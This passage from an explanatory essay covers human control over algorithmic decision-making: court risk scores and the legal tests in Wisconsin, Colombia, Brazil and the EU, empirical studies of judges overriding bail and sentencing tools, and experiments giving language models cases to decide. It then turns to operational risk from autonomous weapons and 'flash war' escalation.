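A judge can also easily meet the requirement of independent reasons after the fact. At a later hearing, the judge who sentenced Loomis said that COMPAS had only reinforced his view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to think that a judge can disregard a score he has already seen.

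All seven justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson thought the court did not understand the tool well enough. At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from the company that makes it. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the decision failed to protect due process.

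The US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis* in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin courts. The same year, in *State v. Walls*, the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a judge could not set a man's probation conditions using a risk assessment while refusing to show him the full results. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), the Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether using such tools violates due process, because the defendant had not objected at sentencing, so defendants can lose the argument if their lawyers do not raise it in time.

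### Colombia and the order of reasoning

In January 2023 a Colombian judge used ChatGPT in a case about a boy with autism. The boy's mother, who was extremely poor, wanted his health insurer to waive the fees for his treatment and pay for his transport. The judge upheld a lower court's ruling in her favor and copied ChatGPT's answers into his judgment, partly to save time on writing. Colombia's Constitutional Court then had to decide whether a judge had really decided the boy's case.

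The Corte Constitucional held in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge. He had stated his position, identified the relevant law and precedent, and concluded that fees were a barrier to a boy's treatment before he questioned the chatbot. The court found the ruling valid but said he had used the tool improperly because he had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility. He had met his duty of privacy, since he entered no personal data about the boy.

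Asking whether the judge reached a view before consulting the chatbot is a better test than looking for a signature, since a judge who has already reached a view is less exposed to automation bias. But the court relied on the judge's own testimony and the structure of his judgment to establish that order. Another judge could consult the chatbot first and still write the sections in the order the court approved.

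The court also allowed judges to ask a general chatbot what autism is or which sources to consult, provided they check the answer, but not how to resolve the case. They must tell the parties that they used the tool, explain its limits, and show which information they took from it and what part it played in the ruling. The court further told judges to avoid "black box" systems, in which people know what goes in and comes out but not how the system processes it. Taken literally, this would exclude ChatGPT and practically every other large language model, which the court clearly did not intend, because it asked judges to evaluate how to use such tools properly and ordered the judicial administration to issue guidance on them. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which runs that administration, also prepared a short guide to the judgment for courts across the country.

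In *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, Losano (2026) asks whether the judge who signs such a ruling or the maker of the software is responsible for its mistakes. T-323 makes the judge responsible for verifying the information.

### Brazil's banned tools

Brazil's national judicial council, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, regulates the tools before any case arises. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) forbids courts to develop or use systems whose results people cannot review, or that make the user completely dependent on a proposed result. Courts also may not base a ruling on systems that predict crime or reoffending from people's traits, characteristics or behaviour. This appears to rule out COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment in Brazilian judgments, even with warnings attached to the score. The resolution also forbids systems that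 rank people to judge the merit of their claims or the plausibility of their testimony, and systems that recognise emotions from biometric patterns.

The resolution allows drafting software, but a judge must interpret, verify and revise any draft it produces and remains fully responsible for the decision, according to Itabira Online, a regional news site. The resolution also requires courts to train judges in the risks of automation and to discontinue any system that turns out to fall under a ban.

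Forbidding risk scores means nobody has to work out how much a score influenced a judge. But it also deprives courts of any accurate and well-tested score, leaving judges to predict reoffending by intuition where the law still requires a prediction. For drafts, the solution still depends on whether judges read them.

### A draft signed unread

A judge who signs a ruling drafted by software without reading it has the authority to change it, and probably the competence, but she has not considered any of the relevant data. Under the European regulators' guidelines, the decision would therefore be solely automated. It would also fail the Colombian test, because she had not reached a decision before the software wrote one, and it would violate the Brazilian duty to verify and revise.

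The Wisconsin rule is the least effective in this case. It requires a judge to state independent factors that support the sentence, and a language model can produce a convincing paragraph of them in seconds. The AI Act doesn't settle the matter either. The maker has complied with Article 14 if the judge could easily have rejected the draft. The court that uses the software must give overseers the support they need, so it might be at fault if, for instance, it gives her 200 drafts a day.

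The larger problem is proof, because an appeal court sees a signed, reasoned judgment and has no obvious way to tell whether the judge read it. An invented precedent, the wrong defendant's name, or a computer log showing that she had the draft open for ten seconds might reveal that she didn't. If the draft is fluent and correct, probably nobody will find out.

### A score that sets the default

In some systems a score could trigger a default result unless the judge intervenes. If a defendant stays in jail because no judge looked at the case in time, the decision is solely automated on any reasonable reading. A default that a judge reviews and usually accepts is harder to classify.

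SCHUFA makes the rate at which decision-makers follow a score important, but that rate can be calculated in more than one way. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 200 have high scores and a default of detention. Judges detain 190 of them and release 600 of the 800 defendants with low scores. Judges and scores therefore agree in 79 per cent of all cases, but a high score leads to detention in 95 per cent of cases. The second figure is more relevant because the CJEU relied on what happened to people with insufficient scores, not on the overall rate of agreement. Using the overall rate could overstate the room left for human judgement when a score is high.

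Even 95 per cent agreement does not prove that judges follow the score. The score and the judge's decision may both rest on the same facts, such as a string of missed court dates. To measure the score's influence, researchers need to compare similar cases that judges decided with and without it.

The Wisconsin limits would forbid such a default at sentencing, at least if the score alone determined the result. Brazil would not allow the score as grounds for the ruling. In Colombia, the ruling in T-323 was upheld because the judge had reasoned before consulting the machine, whereas a judge who starts from the default sees the machine's answer first.

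### An override that needs written reasons

Some rules let a judge depart from a recommendation only if she explains why in writing. She keeps the authority to change the result, so this arrangement probably meets the regulators' test. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that she be able to override the output, but not that overriding be as easy as accepting.

A judge with 40 cases before lunch can accept a recommendation with a click, but departing from it requires her to write a paragraph and exposes her to criticism if the defendant commits another crime. If this burden leads judges to follow the recommendation in almost all cases, the recommendation itself could count as the decision under the SCHUFA reasoning, even though judges are free to reject it every time.

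Written reasons are still useful, because they show an appeal court what the judge noticed and help officials find recurring faults in the tool. The unfairness comes from requiring them only when the judge disagrees with the tool. The Wisconsin court requires reasons for the sentence whether or not the judge agrees with COMPAS, and Abrahamson would have the judge discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses in either case. How often judges override the tool can then serve as a rough check. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases, so a court whose judges depart from it in only 1 per cent would need a good explanation.

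### A small claim decided by software

Finally, a state could let software decide disputes over small debts and give the loser an appeal to a human judge. The first decision would be openly automated. Under the GDPR this can be lawful if a statute authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the result. Only individuals have a right to these safeguards, so a company that loses could not rely on them.

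The Colombian reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because no judge assesses the evidence or reaches a decision before the software does. The AI Act's preamble requires the final decision to remain a human-driven activity. An appeal meets that requirement for people who appeal, but the software's ruling becomes final for everyone else. Some of them will accept the ruling because it is right, while others will give up because the fee is too high, the deadline is too short, or they don't understand the ruling. They may also have a moral claim to a human judge even when the software is accurate, but that is a separate question.

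How the appeal works therefore matters more than whether one exists. A tenant who has lost 300 euros can get the money back with interest, so later correction is far more adequate for her than for a defendant in jail. But the judge has to hear the case afresh and consider the tenant's evidence, preferably before reading the software's reasons. If the judge may only check the ruling for legal errors, no human will ever have decided whether the tenant paid the rent.

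## What judges do with algorithmic advice

The law usually lets a judge override a risk score. Researchers can find out whether judges do so in practice by comparing rulings with recommendations. It is much harder to find out whether overrides lead to better decisions, because nobody can observe what a defendant in jail would have done if released.

An accurate tool does not necessarily improve judges' rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a score can predict well without predicting better than judges. Even a score that outperforms judges on its own can leave their rulings unchanged if they disregard it.

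### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually report a tool's predictive power as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose they pick at random one released defendant who was arrested again and one who was not. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first of them the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the score of the person arrested again and S₀ is the score of the other. If two people who were arrested again had scores of 3 and 6, and three who were not had scores of 1, 2 and 4, there are six pairs. The tool ranks five of them correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

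According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. A review of nine sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82, and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Court tools therefore do better than chance, but a pretrial tool with an AUC of 0.7 still misranks three in ten pairs of defendants with different outcomes.

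The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks defendants by risk. If a tool doubled every defendant's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, although a judge who took the estimates literally would detain far more people. To detect this fault, researchers have to check calibration, meaning whether about 10 per cent of the people with an estimated risk of 10 per cent reoffend. Very few studies report calibration. The AUC also cannot determine how much risk justifies jail, because that is a question of values.

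The outcome data have faults too. Most studies count new arrests or convictions, so they miss unreported crimes and partly measure how heavily the police patrol an area. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts record themselves.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose 100 defendants have the same score. A judge releases 70 of them, and the police later arrest 14 of those, or 20 per cent. The other 30 stay in jail. If they were like the people she released, 6 of them would have been arrested if released. But perhaps she jailed them because she had heard in court that they were threatening witnesses, and 15 of them would have been arrested. A researcher who assumed a rate of 20 per cent for everyone would wrongly conclude that she had picked the 30 no better than at random.

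A judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see, which is called the selective labels problem. It affects any comparison between judges and algorithms, since an algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed.

Judges' decisions are also harder to study when judges have aims other than preventing crime. A sentencing judge may imprison a low-risk offender as punishment for a serious offence, and the data can make this look like a mistaken prediction when it isn't one. Bail cases are easier to study because the law often limits judges to considering the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence.

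### An algorithm for New York bail cases

The best-known early comparison, by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), tested an algorithm that no judge had used. They trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and simulated releasing people in order of the model's predicted risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the simulated policy could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

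Kleinberg and colleagues could estimate the missing outcomes because the court assigned cases more or less at random to judges of differing strictness. A lenient judge releases many people whom a strict one would jail, and how those people behave after release shows what the strict judge's detainees would probably have done. No such evidence exists for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the researchers tried different assumptions about them.

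The study also found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants facing minor charges often went free.

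These results persuaded many people that algorithms could improve bail decisions. But the results are for a model more complex than most courts use, and they assume that the court follows it. The gains may be lost if judges can override the tool.

### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first randomised field trial of a risk score with a real judge. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they came in. For even-numbered cases only, the judge received a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. In all cases the judge had a police affidavit and could hear from the lawyers.

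The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people in their first case of the study. The judge gave a signature bond to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the printout and 705 of the 948 in the group with it.

The totals conceal some movement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with the first, cross-tabulated the judge's decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw:

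| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Share in agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched 70 per cent of the tool's recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. Seeing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, so a court that measured reliance by the rate of agreement would greatly overestimate the tool's influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a related mistake when they write that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. That figure is for the cases without the printout.

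The trial lets researchers compare judges' mistakes in the two groups even though some outcomes are missing. They can see when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who is then arrested, but not when a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble with a signature bond. Let q be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and r the share who received one and did stay out of trouble. The share given cash bail unnecessarily is then q − r. Nobody knows q, but because chance decided who was in which group, it should be about the same in both, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's share from the other's.

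Imai and colleagues' preliminary figures illustrate this for new arrests. Without the printout, 494 of 943 people (52.4 per cent) received a signature bond and were not arrested again, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 per cent) with it. The share of people given cash bail unnecessarily was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower with the printout, although the share itself remains unknown. The share of visible mistakes was also slightly lower, at 21.3 per cent compared with 22.4 per cent without the printout.

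Differences this small can easily be due to chance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the data and found no significant change in either kind of mistake, overall or by race or sex. It also found no sign that the printout had made the judge's rejections of the recommendation more accurate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. No group in the trial had its bail set this way, so they could calculate only upper and lower bounds. Following the tool would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. The bounds on the overall error rate for new arrests were too wide to show whether the judge or the PSA did better. The data show that the judge's decisions were better only if unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times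 as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better.

They also estimated that a judge should follow the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for a new arrest are both fairly high and the tool has flagged a risk of violence. The tool did not flag the invented 21-year-old for violence, so the judge would do better to ignore his scores. But showing the printout only in the right cases would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point.

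Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results from the trial as an illustration of the method, not as the final analysis. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) stresses that the study involved only one judge. It argues that a judge who sees a score in only half the cases may ignore it to treat everyone alike, and might respond more strongly if it came with every file. The judge could also learn from the printouts what the tool penalises and apply this to the other cases, which would make the two groups look more similar than they should. The absence of an effect in Dane County therefore does not prove that a county-wide scheme would have none.

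### Kentucky and Virginia

Two American states changed their rules for all judges at once, so researchers could study full adoption, though without random assignment. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail cases in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that the release rate rose only a little and that the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

The economist Albright (2023) found a stronger effect in a narrower set of Kentucky cases. The reform added a recommendation to the risk score in only some cases, so she could separate the recommendation's effect from the score's. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their bail decisions even though the predictions had stayed the same. According to Albright, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

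The two studies are compatible, because a recommendation can matter a great deal in close cases while hardly affecting the rest. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that release was officially recommended. This differs from automation bias, since such a judge may have checked the case carefully and still prefer the choice that is easier to defend, so better information about the tool's errors would not change her behaviour much.

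Kentucky's judges overrode the lenient recommendation in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, according to a summary of the findings in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026). Because judges could override the recommendation, the reform widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

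In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gains in public safety that its designers had expected.

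Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the tool, there would have been less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, and that assumption failed in the example of the 100 defendants.

Virginia also shows why overrides in sentencing are hard to evaluate. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many judges think it lowers blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may still agree with the prediction. The same study found that judges also departed from the tool by giving Black offenders longer sentences, which no theory of blame would justify.

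### Are the overrides any good?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied the quality of overrides directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their data come from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where judges received a risk report with two scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. A score of 6 for new criminal activity led to a recommendation to detain. The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

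The judge in Dane County followed much the same pattern, rejecting 11 per cent of the signature bonds and 48 per cent of the cash bail that the printouts recommended. Judges in both places clearly did not follow the tool automatically. But the recommendation influenced judges in the mid-Atlantic city, where release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

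A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks its score is wrong for a particular person. Only the second reason tests her predictions, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them, or 20 per cent, miss court or are arrested again. The researchers estimate what the rate would have been if she had released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores instead. If it would have been 18 per cent, her departures from the tool's ranking raised the rate by two percentage points. A judge who is more lenient than the tool but follows its ranking would show no difference.

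Some of those 80 low-scoring people were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimated those outcomes from other judges' cases, which they could do because the court assigned cases almost at random. Without these estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from zero to 98 per cent, depending on the assumptions about jailed defendants.

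The researchers found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The results held when they looked at missed court dates and new arrests separately, and when they allowed for judges who care more about some kinds of misconduct than others.

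The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for people with similar records, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are a better one. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

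The finding about the best judges needs some caution. The study covered only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so a tenth of them is about six people.

Angelova and colleagues' findings appear to conflict with the Dane County trial, in which following the PSA would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. Much of the conflict may come from how the studies compare tools with judges. In the group without printouts, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of people, while the judge imposed it on 25 per cent. A harsher rule will nearly always produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people just as well. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by holding the release rate fixed. A tool could rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend too much bail because its designers set the threshold too low.

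### Control without improvement

These studies are awkward for defenders of human control. Frequent overrides are good evidence that judges remained in charge, but most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made worse predictions when they overrode the tool. Their rulings would still easily pass legal tests of whether a human had real influence on the decision. A judge who accepted every recommendation might look like a rubber stamp but release the right people more often.

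Experiments with members of the public had similar results. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) asked volunteers to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without an algorithm's advice. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those with advice made more accurate predictions, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected Black and white high-risk defendants differently. In another experiment of the same year, participants changed their prediction after seeing the advice in only 7 per cent of cases. Because volunteers work from a short description and do not face a courtroom or the consequences, the experiments are better evidence of how people combine a number with their own guess than of how judges behave.

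Courts may still have good reason to let judges override algorithmic advice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and tried to reproduce each magistrate's decisions with simple rules based on the court's data. Depending on the magistrate, between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions fitted none of the rules that did this well. The researchers then read the records for a sample of these cases, and every one involved a mistake in the data, charges from outside the county that the data did not include, or some detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. A tool using only the court's data would have missed all of these.

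The same study gives a reason not to idealise human discretion. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate decided them the same way 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. Although the magistrates had ample control over their decisions, a defendant's chance of release depended heavily on who was sitting that day.

Human discretion clearly worked in another trial, though in child protection rather than in court. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly gave social workers access to a risk score for some of 4,681 reported families. The workers decided which families to investigate and could ignore the score. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injury by 21 per cent without increasing the number of investigations. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the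 highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

Those workers decided in teams of about five, wrote down their discussion, and had information that the tool lacked. A bail judge decides alone. She may also have information that the tool lacks, but Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges cannot tell which parts of it matter. These differences may explain why discretion helped in one setting and not in the other, but the studies also differ in the tool, the task and the outcome, so this explanation is uncertain.

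Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the research up to 2025 that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also see no evidence that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and think this should calm fears of automation bias. The first conclusion is well supported. A review of 22 studies without random assignment did find lower rates of imprisonment and reoffending where courts used the scores, but more than half had a serious risk of bias.

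The second conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Albright's results show that an official recommendation can sway close cases, and the Dane County judge's decisions did move towards the printout's advice, but no one knows whether those changes were improvements. The research also covers only a few simple tools, nearly all in the United States, and judges may respond differently to a system that gives them reasons as well as a number.

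### Language models given a case to decide

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County data to test a language model. They gave Llama 3, an openly available model from 2024, the same facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the PSA, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. Llama 3 and the judge generally did not differ significantly in missed risks. The model had no access to the affidavit or the lawyers' arguments, so the test provides little evidence on whether a newer model that read the whole file would do better.

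In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to repeat an experiment that two other scholars had run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in an international war crimes case. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared, which should make no legal difference, and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision, which should. The human judges responded to the defendant and not to the precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

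The model did what judges should do according to legal textbooks. Posner and Saran were guarded about this result and described the model as a formalist, a judge who applies rules without regard to the circumstances. Good judges sometimes depart from a rule because it would produce an injustice in the case before them. The experiment cannot show whether the human judges were doing this or were just swayed by a likeable defendant. It also used a single case with one clear legal issue.

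In the original experiment, the defendant's character made the difference to the federal judges' decisions, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention it. Anyone who hopes to control a machine by reading its reasons, including a judge who reviews a draft, faces the same problem, because the reasons may be sound and still not be what produced the result.

### Checking a draft and checking a number

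In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had issued an opinion in a securities case that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said members of their staff had used the AI tools ChatGPT (in New Jersey) and Perplexity (in Mississippi). Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review was complete.

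These cases show that a polished text can pass through a judge's office and onto the public record without anyone there noticing that parts of it are false. The parties noticed the errors. They had a motive to read closely and knew enough to see that a name or quotation was wrong. A defendant without a lawyer would have been much less likely to catch a misquoted precedent. The cases do not show how often judges overlook mistakes in a draft, because the judges said the normal checks had not been carried out.

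A PSA printout is comparatively quick to verify, because the defence can check its nine facts against the record. But the judge cannot tell from the printout whether the tool predicts well, because only follow-up studies can establish that.

A draft ruling might cite 20 earlier cases. If each takes six minutes to look up, checking them all takes two hours, which may be longer than writing a short ruling would have taken. An invented case is the easiest mistake to find, because a search of the law reports turns up nothing. To find out whether the draft misdescribes a real case, the judge has to read the case. Checking the references won't reveal that the draft left out a precedent or a witness who contradicts the result. She can find that omission only if she knows the file herself.

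Rejecting a draft also takes more work than rejecting a score, because the judge has to write another draft, or at least work out what is wrong with the first, rather than just reach a different conclusion. The high override rates in studies of risk scores are therefore a poor guide to how often judges will reject drafts.

Researchers studying drafts will also struggle to tell whether an override improved a ruling, because most rulings, unlike bail predictions, have no later outcome to test them against. Panels of experienced judges could grade rulings without knowing who or what had drafted them, but the judges may not agree, since the Harris County magistrates agreed with each other on similar bail cases only slightly more than half the time.

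## When loss of control becomes dangerous

Losing control does more harm when the failure spreads or nobody can stop it in time. A judge who signs a draft containing an invented precedent has lost control of that ruling, but the damage is limited to one case, and the parties may notice the error. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) set aside law and ethics and asked only whether control over weapons works. In his account, operators control a system if they can predict how it will behave where they use it and correct it when it behaves differently. The risk depends on how likely they are to lose control and on the system's "damage potential", the harm it can do before somebody corrects it.

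### One fault in many weapons

Armed forces install the same software in every weapon of a given type. If developers miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions, those conditions can make every weapon in the area misidentify the same kind of object. The weapons then keep attacking until someone notices and stops them or they run out of ammunition. This becomes a disaster if there are many weapons, each can attack more than once, and operators cannot quickly recall them.

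Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars and assumes the same targeting fault in each. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, so it will hit the wrong object only if one is nearby. Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for over two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it can strike only once. The other two are hypothetical drones with several missiles. One needs a controller's approval before each launch, so the controller can stop it after the first mistake. The other needs no approval and can repeat the mistake until it runs out of missiles.

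A simple formula shows how the conditions combine:

expected wrongful attacks = n × r × t × p

Here n is the number of weapons, r is the number of attacks each makes per hour, t is the number of hours until shutdown, and p is the share of attacks that are wrongful. Suppose 100 weapons have the same fault, each attacks six times an hour, commanders need half an hour to shut them down, and 5 per cent of the attacks are wrongful. The weapons would make 300 attacks, 15 of them wrongful. A single weapon would make three attacks, of which 0.15 would be wrongful on average, or about one for every seven such failures. If the shutdown took two hours, the 100 weapons would make 60 wrongful attacks. Commanders might well need that long, because 95 per cent of the attacks would hit proper targets and the results would look normal at first.

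Unrelated faults could do as much harm in total. If the weapons operated for half an hour a day and each had its own fault that appeared on one day in 100, there would also be about 15 wrongful attacks in 100 days. These would be spread over the 100 days, whereas a shared fault would cause all 15 in the same half hour. Scharre thinks people are less prone to such clusters, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, though shared training can give soldiers the same bad habits, as it did with the Patriot crews.

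In the clearest example of a shared fault in Scharre's report, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre also cites an estimate that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably do little harm.

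The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" explains why careful organisations still miss such faults. According to Perrow, accidents are inevitable over a long enough time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and in which one failure leads to the next before people can respond. His main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. In war, an enemy also looks for such weaknesses.

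Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents will happen. Airliners are also complex, but they rarely have accidents. Once an army finds a fault shared by its weapons, it can also correct it in all of them, whereas it has to retrain soldiers one by one. This makes repeated accidents less likely but does not help the victims of the first one. Limits on the number of weapons, their ammunition and their operating time reduce the damage even if nobody knows about the fault.

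### Escalation faster than leaders can react

Suppose two states in a crisis send armed drones to patrol a disputed border. One drone destroys a radar that would be a lawful target in wartime, the other side's systems return fire, and the first side's systems respond. Leaders on both sides learn of a battle that neither ordered and have minutes to decide whether it was an accident. This can happen only if both states let machines fire without approval and neither has tested its systems against the other's, which are secret. Scharre thinks states might choose autonomous drones for such patrols because they put no pilot at risk and can respond even if the enemy jams their communications.

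*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "flash war" for this fear. The term alludes to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. An official American report blamed a program that carried out a large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours, setting off reactions among high-speed trading programs. Other researchers dispute this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market.

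The crash shows how rival algorithms can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but nobody can impose such a pause on both sides in a war. However, trading programs interact far more often than weapons do, so in that respect the comparison exaggerates the danger.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve more missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a nuclear war. Calling Washington would hardly have helped because, as Scharre points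 out, the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. Petrov doubted the warning because he considered the context, but context can also mislead people, as it did the crew of the Vincennes.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. A state that does this in a real crisis may leave itself less time to reconsider. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. The study was exploratory, and a wargame can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

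Perhaps the best objection to the flash-war account is that states can see the danger and make their gravest decisions slowly. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fast defences might also give leaders more time, because a state that can shoot down the first missiles has less need to retaliate at once. But the promises cover only nuclear weapons, and a flash war could start with conventional ones.

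### Language models in simulated crises

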